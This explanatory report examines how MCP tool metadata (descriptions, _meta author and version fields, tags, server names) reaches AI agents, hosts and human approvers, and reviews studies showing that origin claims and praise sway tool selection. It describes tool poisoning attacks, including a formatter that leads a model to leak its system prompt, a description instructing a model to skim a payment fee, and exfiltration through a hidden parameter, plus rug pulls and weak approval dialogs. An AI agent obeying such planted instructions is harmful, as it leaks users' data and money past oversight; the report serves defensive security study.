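# Tool metadata and tags as a trust signal: can fields such as version and author mislead an AI agent?

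## What a tool definition says and who writes it

A tool is a function that an AI agent's language model can call, for example to look up the weather or query a database. The model normally receives a short record called the tool definition rather than the function's code. The tool's supplier writes this definition, which gives the tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs the function takes. Suppliers can also add labels such as a version number, an author or category tags. These labels are usually claims that nobody except the supplier has checked, even though they read like facts.

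The best-documented case is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that AI applications use to discover and call tools offered by separate programs. *MCP Tools*, an article by Beretta, Carlock and Pease for Elastic Security Labs, dates the protocol to late November 2024. Function calling and ChatGPT's plugins are older, and many of the weaknesses the article describes apply outside MCP too. By July 2026, the protocol's main software development kits had close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the Model Context Protocol's release announcement (2026).

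Revisions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are named by date, and the current one is 2026-07-28. The protocol's roadmap lists March 30, 2027 as the target for the next revision, and the maintainers plan two releases a year from then on, according to *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026).

### How an agent uses a tool

MCP splits the work between two programs. The server offers the tools and writes their definitions. The host is the application in front of the user, such as a chat program or a code editor, and it talks both to the servers and to the model. A host can deal with several servers at once by running several client components, an arrangement already present in the Model Context Protocol's specification of March 2025. (Technical documents often write "client" where they mean the host's side of the connection.)

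Beretta and colleagues trace a user's request for a summary of all alerts for a machine named `web_test`. The host has already sent the server a `tools/list` request and received its tool definitions. It now sends the user's question to the model, along with the names, descriptions and parameters of the available tools. The model outputs a request to call `get_alerts` for `web_test` but does not run the function itself. Some hosts then ask the user to approve the call, while others proceed without asking. The host sends `tools/call` to the server, which runs the function and returns the alerts. The host then sends the alerts to the model so that it can write an answer.

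The supplier's text is therefore in front of the model before it picks a tool, including the text of tools that it never picks.

A person can intervene only at the acceptance step. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page (2026) describes tools as model-controlled, meaning that the model may find and invoke them on its own, and recommends that a human always be able to deny a call. This recommendation is a SHOULD rather than a MUST, so implementers may depart from it. Beretta and colleagues observe that users of agents now accept tool calls wholesale.

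### One definition, field by field

Their article includes a small tool written with FastMCP, an open-source Python framework for building MCP servers. The tool is a Python function named `add` that takes two integers and returns their sum. A short description, "Add two numbers", appears directly under the function's first line. Above the function, the developer attaches two tags, `basic_function` and `test`, and free-form data that gives the version as 1.0 and the author as `elastic-security`.

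FastMCP turns this into the record that travels to the host. In outline, without the display title and the output schema that the framework can generate, the record looks like this:

```json
{
  "name": "add",
  "description": "Add two numbers",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "int_1": { "type": "integer" },
      "int_2": { "type": "integer" }
    },
    "required": ["int_1", "int_2"]
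  },
  "_meta": {
    "version": "1.0",
    "author": "elastic-security",
    "fastmcp": { "tags": ["basic_function", "test"] }
  }
}
```

The `name` comes from the Python function's name. It should be unique within one server, but two servers can each offer a tool named `search`, so the host has to tell them apart. The `description` comes from the function's docstring, the text under its first line, where the supplier can write anything.

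The `inputSchema` lists the parameters and their types, here two integers. FastMCP generates it from the code and, according to its documentation, validates each incoming call against the function's signature. If a supplier gets a parameter's type wrong, calls start to fail and someone notices. The rest of the record isn't checked this way, so a tool that lists the wrong author still adds 2 and 4 correctly.

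The `_meta` field is the open-ended part of the definition. The host receives the version and author in it exactly as the developer typed them. FastMCP puts tags under its own key, `_fastmcp` in version 2 of the framework and `fastmcp` in version 3, so that they don't collide with the developer's entries. According to FastMCP's *Tool Operations* page, servers from other frameworks may not send this structure.

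Version, author and tags are not official fields in an MCP tool definition. GenMCP, a software library that generates its data types from the official schema of July 2026, has eight fields for a tool: name, title, description, icons, input schema, output schema, annotations and `_meta`. (Annotations are the supplier's statements about how the tool behaves, such as "read-only".) In the previous revision's schema, which Docs.rs' *Struct Tool* page reproduces, only the name and input schema are required. Developers or frameworks choose whether to add a version, author or tags, which have no defined meaning in the protocol.

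The word "version" can mean two different things inside one record. The "1.0" in Elastic's example is in the free-form data, which FastMCP only passes on. Since its version 3, FastMCP has also had a separate `version` argument, which it acts on. According to FastMCP's *Versioning* page, if a developer registers several versions of a tool under one name, clients see and run the highest by default. The page gives the example of an `add` tool whose version 1.0 returns the sum of two numbers and whose version 2.0 returns the sum plus 100. A client that doesn't request a version gets 2.0. The framework compares the numbers, and the developer decides whether a higher number means an improvement.

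Beretta and colleagues show that a developer can set these fields. They also asked a language model to check the `add` tool for signs of malicious activity, and it found none. But they did not test whether a false author or an inflated version changes an agent's behavior, so their article provides no evidence on whether the labels mislead agents.

### Five places for a version or an author

A tool's author or version may appear in any of five places, and different people can be responsible for each.

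| Place | Who fills it in | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The description text | The developer who writes the tool | A sentence naming a maker or a release |
| `_meta` in the tool definition | The same developer, or the framework on the developer's behalf | `"author": "elastic-security"` |
| The server's own name and version | The developer who sets up the server | `ExampleServer`, `1.0.0` |
| The registry entry | The publisher who lists the server in a directory | `"version": "1.0.0"` in a file named `server.json` |
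| The software package | The publisher of the package on a service such as npm | Package version `1.0.0` |

In a small project, all of these people may be the same person. When a company repackages somebody else's code as a tool, they may be strangers, and the five answers can then disagree even if nobody lied.

The protocol does define a name and version for the server itself. A developer using the official TypeScript kit passes both to the constructor, the code that creates the server. Client and server used to open their connection with a handshake, but the July 2026 revision removed it, and servers should now attach their name and version to every result they return, according to the Model Context Protocol's changelog (2026). The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) warns that these values are "self-reported by the sender and are not verified by the protocol". The maintainers intend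 them for display, logging and debugging, and advise implementers not to base security decisions on them. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* page (2026), which covers the request by which a client asks a server to identify itself, repeats the warning.

That warning is hard to reconcile with how people use names. Adobe's guide for developers of MCP servers advises them to treat the server's name as an identifier because clients and users recognise the server by it. Both pieces of advice are reasonable, but together they mean that users recognise a server by a name that the protocol does not verify. The *Tools* page adds that the name is not even guaranteed to be unique.

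The official Model Context Protocol (MCP) Registry, which is still in preview, has stricter rules, at least about form. *Versioning Published MCP Servers* requires each entry to have a version string that differs from those of the server's earlier entries. The publisher cannot change the string or any other part of the entry after publication. This stops a publisher from quietly rewriting an old claim, but it doesn't ensure that the claim was true when published.

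The registry entry also lists the version of the underlying package, which need not match the entry's own version. The maintainers advise publishers to align the two "to prevent confusion", but one of their own examples is a server at 1.3.0 with an npm package at 1.3.0 and a NuGet package at 1.0.0. A publisher who only wants to correct the entry's text can release it as 1.2.3-1 and leave the package at 1.2.3. A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of tampering. The entry for a remote server can list a web address and no package, in which case the user has no local copy of the code to check.

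### Tool poisoning and rug pulls

Two kinds of attack come up throughout the literature on MCP, and false labels are easy to confuse with them.

Tool poisoning means placing instructions to the model inside a tool definition. Beretta and colleagues give a harmless example, a database tool whose description includes an instruction to present every result as a rhyme. In a more harmful example, they tested a code-formatting tool with an extra "context" parameter on GitHub Copilot, and the model filled the parameter with part of its system prompt, a list of its other tools and details of the user's workspace. They also describe a quote-of-the-day tool whose description includes an instruction to skim a 0.5% fee whenever the model uses a separate payment tool. The model doesn't have to call the quote tool for this to work, because the description is already in its context.

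A rug pull is a change to a tool's definition or behaviour after the user has approved the tool. Servers may legitimately change their tools, and MCP has a notification for changes to the list of tools, which servers that support it should send to clients that have asked for it. However, the party making the change is also the one announcing it. Because the notification only concerns the list of tools, a supplier can rewrite the code behind an unchanged definition without having to announce it. A change also doesn't require a new version number, because the protocol's tool definition has no version field.

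A false author name is hard to catch by reading because it contains no instructions to the model and can be in the definition, unchanged, from the first day. The detection prompt in the Elastic article has a model look for things like data theft, added web addresses and encoded text. Such a scan would find little in the string "elastic-security", which is the same whoever types it.

The boundary is not perfectly sharp. In one of the article's examples, a file-reading tool imitates a legitimate one. Its description calls it a secure replacement that checks every path against the user's permitted folders, but its code can silently skip the check. Like a false label, the description gives the model a false statement about quality, not a command.

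### Who reads a field, and what follows

A field in a tool definition has four possible readers, the most obvious being the model. In the request that Beretta and colleagues trace, the model receives names, descriptions and parameters but not `_meta`. Hosts differ, however, in which fields they pass on.

The host's code also reads fields and can act on them without involving the model. FastMCP gives developers a few lines of code that keep only the tools with a certain tag. Hosts also use a visibility entry in `_meta` to decide whether to show the model a tool, according to FastMCP's material on apps. Some hosts drop any tool that has no title. In its Chat mode, ChatGPT skips the confirmation prompt for tools that their suppliers have marked as read-only, according to FastMCP.

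The human approver sees only what the host displays. Hosts often hide a tool's metadata by default, which is part of why poisoned descriptions go unnoticed.

The fourth reader is the registry or search system, which uses the metadata before any host has connected. The official registry tries to parse each version string by the usual numbering rules so that it can sort releases and mark one as "latest". If it cannot parse the string, it marks that release as latest anyway. The maintainers recommend that other directories drawing on the registry treat the release marked "latest" as the newer one. A publisher's choice of version format can therefore determine which release comes first, even if the metadata contains no false statements.

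Whether a false field can mislead depends on whether it reaches a reader, whether that reader acts on it, and whether anyone checks it first. These conditions depend on the reader as much as on the field. For example, the `add` tool has the tag "test". If a host filters tools by tag, a false tag determines whether the model is offered the tool, even if the model never sees the tag. The version "1.0" in the same record reaches the same host but has no effect unless somebody has written code that uses it.

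Checks also vary, and most of those described so far concern format. The registry rejects version strings that look like ranges, such as "1.x", and requires each version to be unique, but it does not test whether release 2.0 contains what its publisher claims. FastMCP's input validation goes further by comparing each call with the actual function, but it checks only the structure of the data.

For the author name given for the `add` tool, the answer to the first question depends on whether the host copies `_meta` into the text it gives the model. The Elastic article doesn't answer the second question. On the third, neither FastMCP nor the protocol checks the name.

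## Which fields reach the model and which stay in the software

The host receives every field of a tool definition, but the model receives only what the host passes on. The host first converts the definition to the format that the model's provider expects. This conversion usually omits the version, author and tags, unless the supplier has written them into the description.

### The conversion step

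After the host receives the server's reply to `tools/list`, it has to describe the tools to a model in the provider's own format. In OpenAI's function format, which many other programs accept, a tool consists mainly of a name, a description and a set of parameters.

The conversion can be very short. In vllm-mlx's *vllm_mlx.mcp.tools*, a reference page for a program that runs language models on Apple computers, one function copies the tool's full name, its description and its input schema. For the `add` tool from the Elastic article, the result would look roughly like this:

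```json
{
  "type": "function",
  "function": {
    "name": "add",
    "description": "Add two numbers",
    "parameters": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "int_1": { "type": "integer" },
        "int_2": { "type": "integer" }
      },
      "required": ["int_1", "int_2"]
    }
  }
}
```

The version "1.0", the author `elastic-security` and both tags are missing because the function copies only three fields. It ignores the rest whether they are true or false, so leaving them out isn't a security measure.

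OpenAI's Agents SDK has a similar function, *mcpToFunctionTool*. Its reference page lists the fields of the MCP tool it accepts as a name, an optional description and an input schema. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) identifies these three fields as the metadata that MCP clients pass to the model.

The input schema can also contain prose, because each parameter may have a description. If a supplier wrote an author's name into the description of `int_1`, the name would pass through the conversion just as it would in the main description.

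### What happens to the other fields

Pydantic AI is a Python framework for building agents. According to Pydantic, the company behind it, each tool definition has a `metadata` entry that the framework does not send to the model. For MCP tools, this entry contains `_meta` and the annotations. Developers can use the entry to filter tools or change their behavior.

Pydantic AI can also send the model the schema of a tool's return value if a developer turns that option on. When a provider has no field for the schema, the framework adds it to the tool's description as JSON text, so the model may read a description that differs from the one the supplier wrote.

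LangChain, another agent framework, has an MCP adapter (still in beta) that stores annotations, `_meta` and the server's identity in the tool's metadata. LangChain calls this data the tool's "MCP provenance", although the server supplies this information about itself. According to LangChain's *metadata* page, the framework passes a tool's metadata to callback handlers, which are functions that developers write to log or monitor calls. Neither this page nor the adapter's page lists the model as a recipient, but neither rules it out as plainly as Pydantic does.

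OpenAI can also connect to an MCP server on an application's behalf. OpenAI's *Class RealtimeMcpListTools.Tool* lists a tool's name, description, input schema and annotations. In this case, the annotations reach OpenAI's API, but it is unknown whether OpenAI shows them to the model.

| Software | Goes to the model | Stays in the software | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pydantic AI | Name, description, parameters | `_meta`, annotations | Where a separate title goes |
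| LangChain's adapter | Name, description, parameters | `_meta`, annotations and server identity, stored as metadata | Whether any setting sends the metadata to the model |
| *mcpToFunctionTool* (OpenAI Agents SDK) | Name, description, parameters | The function's declared input has no other fields | What other parts of the kit do with title, annotations and `_meta` |
| OpenAI's own connection to a server | Name, description, parameters | Unknown | Whether the model reads annotations; what happens to `_meta` |

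Tags have no entry of their own because FastMCP puts them inside `_meta`, so a host that withholds `_meta` from the model also withholds the tags. The title is mainly for people. If a developer leaves it out, FastMCP uses the title in the annotations or, if there isn't one, derives it from the tool's name, turning `find_products` into "Find Products".

The protocol doesn't require any of this, and some developers want the model to read parts of `_meta`. Nuxt's toolkit for MCP servers lets a developer supply examples of correct input, which are meant to help AI models, and sends them to the client in `_meta`. The examples help only if the host copies them into the model's input. A host that copied all of `_meta` to do this would also pass on the author and version. In another toolkit, mcp-use, *Interface ToolDefinition* distinguishes the "LLM-facing description" from `_meta`, which it describes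 as extension metadata.

### Why reaching the client is not reaching the model

FastMCP passes a developer's `meta` entries on to the client, and since a change in January 2026 (pull request 2895) it has always included a tool's tags and version in its responses. The model still may not see the tags and version.

FastMCP sends its responses to the client, which is ordinary software inside the host. A field reaches the model only if the host includes it in a separate request to the model's provider. FastMCP's developers don't control that request. Their change gives the host's code more data, but the model receives none of it until someone writes code to copy it into that request.

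Developers of most hosts have no reason to write such code for a field like `author`. A Model Context Protocol blog post from March 2026 points out that off-the-shelf clients won't read a `_meta` key they don't recognise. The post recommends `_meta` for organisations that run both the server and the client, since they can agree on what a key means. No such agreement covers Elastic's `author` entry outside Elastic's own software.

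FastMCP's documentation similarly says that annotations inform client applications without taking up space in the model's prompt. This is probably true of the usual design, and it fits Pydantic AI. But FastMCP is a framework for servers, so it can't guarantee what every host does. The same page says that Claude uses annotations to "understand tool safety profiles", but doesn't specify whether "Claude" means the application or the model.

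### Descriptions pass through unchecked

If the description is the main route to the model, it matters whether anything checks it on the way. In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a November 2026 security workshop, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) looked for such a check in the code of twelve configurations. Eleven were frameworks, including LangChain, Pydantic AI, CrewAI, LlamaIndex and Google's ADK, and the twelfth was the OpenAI API without a framework, as a baseline.

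Shaikh and Montaruli located where in the code each of the eleven frameworks passes the supplier's description to the model. They give the file and line number for eight frameworks, and the file and relevant function or class for the other three. They found no validation of the description in any of them. No framework checked for instructions to the model, encoded text, web addresses, claims of authority or unusual length. The frameworks also didn't compare a description with the one the server had sent earlier, so a rewritten author line would go unnoticed.

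Three features that look like protection don't check whether a tool's description is true. Agno can ask the user to confirm a call before running it, but the user approves the action without inspecting the description that led the model to propose it. Smolagents can run code in an isolated environment, which limits the damage but doesn't change what the model reads. Pydantic AI checks that an input schema has the right structure, but it treats the description as just a string. It also rejects two tools with the same name from different servers, which happened to block 14 of the study's 45 attack scenarios, but a tool with a new name and a false author still passes.

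The vendors' replies suggest that much of this is deliberate. When Shaikh and Montaruli reported the missing validation to LangChain, its maintainers answered that the library is supposed to pass on information exactly as the MCP server provides it. Deepset, which makes Haystack, answered that users should vet third-party servers as they would any other outside service. There is a case for this position, because a library that silently edited descriptions would cause confusing faults, and it has no obvious way to know who a server's real author is. But it leaves the checking to others, and most finished applications don't do it either. In November 2025, Huang and colleagues registered tools with obviously malicious descriptions in seven clients. Five accepted them without any static check, while Cline and Gemini CLI had partial checks.

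Shaikh and Montaruli built a simple scanner that flags tool descriptions with instruction patterns (such as an imperative verb followed by a tool name or web address), encoded content or more than 500 characters. It rejected 20 of their 45 scenarios and wrongly flagged 9 of 125 harmless descriptions, six of them because they legitimately mentioned a neighbouring tool. Neither this scanner nor the detection prompt in the Elastic article would flag a false author claim such as "Maintained by Elastic Security".

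#### Tools that look like code

Most frameworks give the model a structured function definition, like the JSON record above. The exception in the study is smolagents. It has the model write Python, so it shows each tool as a Python object, with the supplier's description in the docstring, where it looks like code documentation.

Shaikh and Montaruli argue that this blurs the boundary between the tool and injected text, because models learned to resist manipulation mainly in structured definitions. Smolagents did have the highest attack success rate of the twelve frameworks. But the study did not test smolagents with structured definitions, and smolagents also validates tool calls very lightly, so the format may not be the whole explanation. The effect is untested for provenance claims. Python programmers often name an author in a docstring, so a false name would look normal there.

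#### What the study leaves open about annotations

Shaikh and Montaruli tested a category of attack they call "annotation injection" and concluded that annotation fields are an effective way to get instructions to the model. But their scenario files define only a tool name, a poisoned description and an input schema, so the malicious text may have reached the model through the description. One of the frameworks they tested, Pydantic AI, does not send annotations to the model, according to its documentation. Their result does not establish that the other frameworks send annotations to it.

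### Filters that run before the model

Software also uses fields to filter tools, first on the supplier's own server. FastMCP lets a developer disable tools by tag, and the server leaves disabled tools out of its reply to `tools/list`. The host can then filter the tools it receives. In Pydantic AI, a developer can write a selector, a rule that picks out tools whose metadata contains certain entries, including nested ones. The metadata includes `_meta`, so a selector can match on an author or a tag.

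With tool search, a host can hide most tool definitions until they are needed, because hundreds of them would take up much of the model's context. In Pydantic AI, a developer marks a tool for deferred loading, and the model can't see it until a search or another tool's result reveals it. Labels on hidden tools matter only if the search uses them. In Google Cloud's registry, it apparently doesn't yet. *McpTool* states that tags for semantic search across tools (search by meaning rather than exact words) are outside the scope of the first version.

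Developers have these filters, but users mostly don't. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, no MCP client let users filter tools by their annotations as of March 2026. The post cites GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on, as the closest equivalent in production.

### What approval dialogs show

The maintainers of the MCP software kit rejected Shaikh and Montaruli's report about rug pulls, replying that the host's review of tool calls is the protection. That protection depends heavily on what a person can see when asked for approval.

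A person asked to approve a tool call often sees very little of the tool's metadata. The sample approval prompt in OpenAI's Agents SDK documentation prints the tool's name and parameters and asks for a yes or no. It omits the description, server name, version and author. Developers can add more, but those who copy the sample unchanged will show users nothing about who supplied the tool.

Huang and colleagues took screenshots of the approval dialogs in the seven clients they studied and rated how well users could see a call's parameters. They rated Cline high, Cursor and Langflow low, and Claude Desktop, Continue, Gemini CLI and Claude Code partial. Cline's high rating is not entirely consistent with the paper's statement that its users have to scroll sideways to read complete values. In the attack they demonstrate, stolen data sits in a parameter named `sidenote`, beyond the visible part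 of the dialog. The clients have probably changed since November 2025, so the individual ratings may be out of date.

When a tool runs, the model has the full description in its context, but users typically see only a name and some values. Cline and Claude's command-line client show descriptions on their configuration pages, which a person might read once during setup.

According to the Model Context Protocol blog, no client displayed annotations in its approval prompts as of March 2026, but annotations can still determine whether a prompt appears. LangChain shows developers how to pause an agent for approval only when a tool has a hint marking it as destructive. A supplier who omits the hint can keep the prompt from appearing, and the user then has no prompt in which to notice the omission.

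### One false author in three places

A supplier with no connection to Elastic could publish the `add` tool and claim that Elastic's security team made it. The supplier could put the claim in `_meta`, the description or the server's name.

| Place of the false author | Host software | Model | Person approving the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `_meta` | Receives it, and uses it only if a developer wrote code for it | Doesn't see it in Pydantic AI; unconfirmed elsewhere | Doesn't see it in a prompt that shows only name and parameters |
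| Description | Receives it and passes it on | Reads it word for word | Usually doesn't see it at the time of the call; may see it during setup |
| Server name | Receives it | Sees it only if the host adds it to text for the model | Sees it only if the host displays it |

A false author claim in `_meta` could be an entry such as `"author": "elastic-security"`. Pydantic AI keeps the entry in the metadata. LangChain can also pass it to a callback handler, so a company's logs could list Elastic as the author of every call. The risk is more serious if a developer trusts the entry, for example by writing a selector that admits only tools from `elastic-security`. A tool with the false label would pass that selector, and neither the model nor the user would have read the label.

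The claim might appear in the description, as in "Add two numbers. Maintained by Elastic Security." The conversion keeps the description, so the claim reaches the model alongside the statement of what the tool does and can affect which tool the model picks. The person approving the call would typically see `add` and two integers.

The server's name is harder to trace because each server has two. The server reports one name itself, and LangChain's adapter keeps it in the metadata. The host uses the other name for the connection and often takes it from a configuration file. In the file that Huang and colleagues used for their tests, the three servers are named `filesystem`, `remote` and `tool-poisoning`, regardless of the names they report.

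Either name can reach the model if the host attaches it to the tool's name. A function in LangChain's library for converting MCP tools can add the server name as a prefix to the tool's name, though this option is off by default. With the prefix on, the model might see `elastic-security_add`. The person approving the call might see it too, since even a minimal prompt shows the tool's name. The server name comes from the code that calls the function, so the claim appears in the prefix only if that code or the configuration repeats it. Users who type the name themselves know where it came from, but Shaikh and Montaruli point out that servers also enter configurations through shared files. In that case, the supplier may have chosen the name the user sees.

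## How claims about origin change which tool a model picks

A sentence about who made or maintains a tool can change how often a model picks it, even if nothing else about the tool differs. The effect varies widely between models, and some ignore such claims. All of the evidence concerns text the model reads, mainly descriptions and names.

### Company names and maintenance claims

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (May 2025) made the first measurement in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took 258 cases from a benchmark, the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard. Each of these cases consists of a user's request and the one tool needed to answer it. They gave the model a second copy of the tool, identical except for a number at the end of its name and an edited description. They ran each case twice, so that each copy came first once, and counted how often the model called each copy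 with correct arguments.

GPT-4.1 used the copy with the sentence "Developed by Google" in 66.7% of trials and the plain copy in 46.5%. (The figures add up to more than 100% because the model could call both copies, as it did in at least 13% of trials.) The gap was far wider with the sentence "This function is actively maintained", at 79.7% against 18.6%.

Each cell in the table below shows how often the model used the copy with the added sentence, then how often it used the plain copy. The figures for o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, come from a larger set of 658 cases.

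| Added sentence | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Developed by Google." | 66.7% / 46.5% | 37.4% / 37.6% | not tested |
| "Trusted by OpenAI." | 55.2% / 42.2% | 39.0% / 36.8% | 76.0% / 8.8% |
| "This function is actively maintained." | 79.7% / 18.6% | 47.7% / 27.1% | 83.8% / 1.7% |

Other companies' names had a similar effect to Google's. When the sentence named one of six companies as the developer, GPT-4.1 used the edited copy 1.29 times (Apple and DeepSeek) to 1.44 times (OpenAI) as often as the plain one. Faghih and colleagues did not test an unknown or invented company, so the model may have responded to these companies' reputations or just to the presence of a named maker. The added length may also explain the effect, since a rewrite that only made the description longer gave a ratio of 1.32.

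GPT-4.1 evidently responded to the meaning of the maintenance claim, or at least to the word "maintained". "This function is maintained" gave a ratio of 4.80, while "This function is contributed to" gave 1.18 despite being one word longer, so length can't explain the effect.

Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, ignored Google's name but still favored the "actively maintained" copy. ToolACE-2-8B, also small and open, ignored both that claim and "Trusted by OpenAI". But o4-mini used the "Trusted by OpenAI" copy more than eight times as often as the plain one. Faghih and colleagues hypothesize that reasoning may amplify such preferences, but o4-mini was the only model they describe as focused on reasoning. They also didn't test it with another company's name, so its preference may be specific to its own maker.

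Newer models have superseded all of these, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. The experiment still shows that an unverified sentence about a tool's origin alone can change a model's choice.

### Endorsements and other praise

Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, tested newer models and separated praise from factual information more carefully. In the main study, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, two small OpenAI models, each chose between two tools for one request. Both tools had the same functional description, but Wang added praise to one and used neutral filler sentences to keep the two texts at a similar length. Every trial was run with the tools in both orders. Wang preregistered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the analysis before collecting the data.

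The praise was of four kinds: superlatives ("world-class"), popularity with other developers, authority, and promises of a good outcome. The authority claims are the closest to a claim about origin. One of them, "Vouched for by well-known software architects", relies on the reputation of unnamed outside experts.

With all four kinds of praise, nano picked the praised tool 96% of the time, up from 53%, and mini picked it 90% of the time, up from 47%, a rise of about 43 percentage points each. Each kind of praise had a smaller effect on its own. A superlative alone added 31 points for nano and 39 for mini, and an authority claim alone added 7 and 24. The 7-point rise for nano was not statistically significant after Wang corrected for running five tests.

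Checkable claims had no extra effect on either model. A precise specification, such as the grid resolution of a weather forecast, added 28 points for nano and 40 for mini, about as much as one superlative did.

An earlier study by Wang, which was exploratory rather than preregistered, covered more models. When a tool's description added only an authority claim, DeepSeek-V3 picked that tool 32 points more often than an even split, GPT-5.4-mini 29 points and o4-mini 24 points. The claim had no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and neither did any of the other kinds of praise when they appeared alone. In a separate experiment, however, Claude picked a sales-heavy description over a neutral one in about 68% of trials. That description was also longer and contained words that hint at capability, so the praise may not explain Claude's preference.

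#### Invented endorsements

In the same exploratory study, Wang tested fabricated claims by comparing a description full of vague praise with one that also contained invented statistics and endorsements. Across four models, the fabrications lowered the share of picks by 2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. GPT-5.4-mini picked the description with fabrications in 84% of trials, compared with 96% for the one with only vague praise.

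Three of the four models already picked the vaguely praised tool almost every time, so false endorsements had little room to increase its selection further. The result is therefore not evidence that they are harmless. It suggests that a supplier who already praises a tool gains little by also inventing details, but it doesn't show what effect an invented endorsement has in an otherwise neutral description.

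#### When the praised tool is the wrong one

In the tests described so far, the two tools were equally good, so swaying the model did no harm to the user. Wang also tested cases where the praised tool was worse. Neither model ever picked the praised tool if its description stated that it didn't cover the region or language the user needed, however it was praised. For example, neither model sent a request for the weather in Nairobi to a tool limited to the United States.

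The results were different for numeric limits. When the praised tool's limit was too small for the task, the full set of praise raised the rate at which nano picked it from 16% to 51%, and mini from 0% to 21%. An authority claim alone raised the rate to 21% for nano and 11% for mini. The worst case was a 300 MB file, for which nano picked a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit in 80% of trials with praise and 50% without it. Nano did better when the limit was in the same unit as the request and far below it, as with an email tool limited to 3 recipients when the user needed 120.

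Praise rarely led either model to pick a tool that requested more access to personal data than it needed. It made nano about 3 points more likely to pick such a tool and had no effect on mini. But in those trials the user stated outright that the tool needed no personal data, which real users seldom do.

#### How firm the results are

Wang calls the preregistered results provisional because two independent raters had yet to judge, without knowing the results, whether any of the praise phrases contained a checkable claim. The study covers two small models choosing between two tools, and budget limits restricted mini's part of the praise study to 3 of the 11 application areas.

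Wang also tested three held-back areas once, after locking the analysis. The full set of praise still worked there, adding 35 points for nano and 31 for mini, but no single kind of praise had a significant effect. The estimates for authority claims were −4 and +2 points. These tests could only detect effects of at least roughly 16 to 26 points, so they may have missed a moderate effect. The evidence that an endorsement works by itself is therefore fairly good for mini in the areas first tested and weak for nano.

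### A tool's place in the list

The order of the tools in the prompt, which no supplier writes, also affects which one a model picks. When Faghih and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 two copies of a tool with the same description, it used the first in 80.2% of trials and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second copy correctly. Wang found a similar effect in 2026 with identical listings, where nano and mini each picked a tool about 72 percentage points more often when it came first.

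Models don't always favor the tool listed first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the second of two neutral listings in 79% of Wang's exploratory trials. Nano also switched to favoring the second listing when the praised tool's numeric limit was too small.

An authority claim affects a model's choice less than first place in the list does. In Wang's preregistered study, nano picked a tool with an authority claim in second place in 56% of trials, while it picked a plain tool in first place in 76%. For mini, the figures were 47% and 86%. The full set of praise outweighed position for nano, which then picked the second tool in 98% of trials.

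Tool order can therefore distort tests of whether labels mislead. If the tool with the false author always comes first, the label will seem to work on a model that merely favors the first tool. A host's developers face the same problem in production, because a model may pick a tool due to the order in which the host loaded the servers.

### Server names against parameters

A server's name can also contain a claim of origin, and some hosts attach that name to the tool's name. Li, Qiao and Gao (2026), in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, measured how much the server's name matters compared with the tool's name, description and parameters. They tested GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus in August and September 2026.

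The five tasks included sending an email, getting the weather and opening an issue on GitHub. The researchers chose two versions of each field. For names and parameters, they took a common form and a less common one from the metadata of 367,174 MCP tools. In the email task, for example, the server was called `email-server` or `message-server`, and the recipient parameter was `to` or `recipient_id`. The tools in each comparison differed only in one field and in a random two-letter suffix that distinguished the servers.

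#### The formula

To separate the effect of a field from the effect of list order, Li and colleagues used a conditional logit model, a standard method for analyzing choices among several options. It gives every tool a score and turns the scores into probabilities:

```
                       exp(β·x_i + γ_i)
P(tool i is picked) = ------------------------------
                       sum over all m tools j of
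                       exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

x_i is 1 if tool i has the common version of the field and 0 if it has the other. For descriptions, 1 stands for the version that explains the parameters. β measures how much the version coded 1 raises a tool's score, and γ_i measures the effect of being in position i instead of last. The exponential function turns each score into a positive weight, and a tool's probability is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights.

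Suppose there are three tools, only one has the favored version, and order has no effect. With β = 0, all three weights are 1 and each tool has a 33% chance of being picked. The median coefficient for server names was 1.48. Since exp(1.48) is about 4.4, the favored tool's chance is 4.4 / (4.4 + 1 + 1), or about 69%. For parameters, the median was 3.82 and exp(3.82) is about 45.6, so the chance is 45.6 / (45.6 + 1 + 1), or about 96%.

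The order in which tools are listed can change these results. Suppose there are two tools, being listed first adds 2 to a tool's score, and the favored tool is listed second. The other tool then has a weight of exp(2), or about 7.4. If the favored tool's server name added 1.48 to its score, it would have a 37% chance of being picked. If its parameters added 3.82 instead, it would still have an 86% chance.

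#### What the coefficients show

The two medians overstate the typical effect because they ignore the direction of the coefficients and include only those whose confidence intervals exclude zero. For server names, 19 of 29 coefficients met that condition, and two of the 19 pointed in the opposite direction from the rest. In the GitHub task, GPT-5.4 mini strongly preferred `github-server`, while Gemini preferred `pygithub-server`. For parameters, 23 of 28 coefficients had intervals that excluded zero, and 22 of those favored the common version. Tool names rarely mattered, and only 6 of their 29 intervals excluded zero.

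When the models chose between two tools that differed only in name, their choice depended almost entirely on which tool was listed first. In the order-placing task, all five models picked the first tool in 92% to 100% of trials.

The server names in this experiment describe functions or, at most, the service that the tool works with, and none is the name of a rival maker. The results therefore show that a server's name can shift a model's choice, but not that a prefix such as `elastic-security` would. Well-chosen parameters had a larger and more reliable effect than names, which suggests that a supplier could win calls more easily by improving a tool's parameters than by making a false claim of origin.

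Models seem to use parameters to judge whether a tool suits the request. When models chose between two tools, renaming one tool's `to` parameter to `recipient_id` cut that tool's share to between 1% and 10%, while renaming it to `receiver` left the share between 35% and 51%. This is probably because `recipient_id` sounds like an internal number and the user had given an email address. The drop largely disappeared when both tools also had a short explanation of each parameter.

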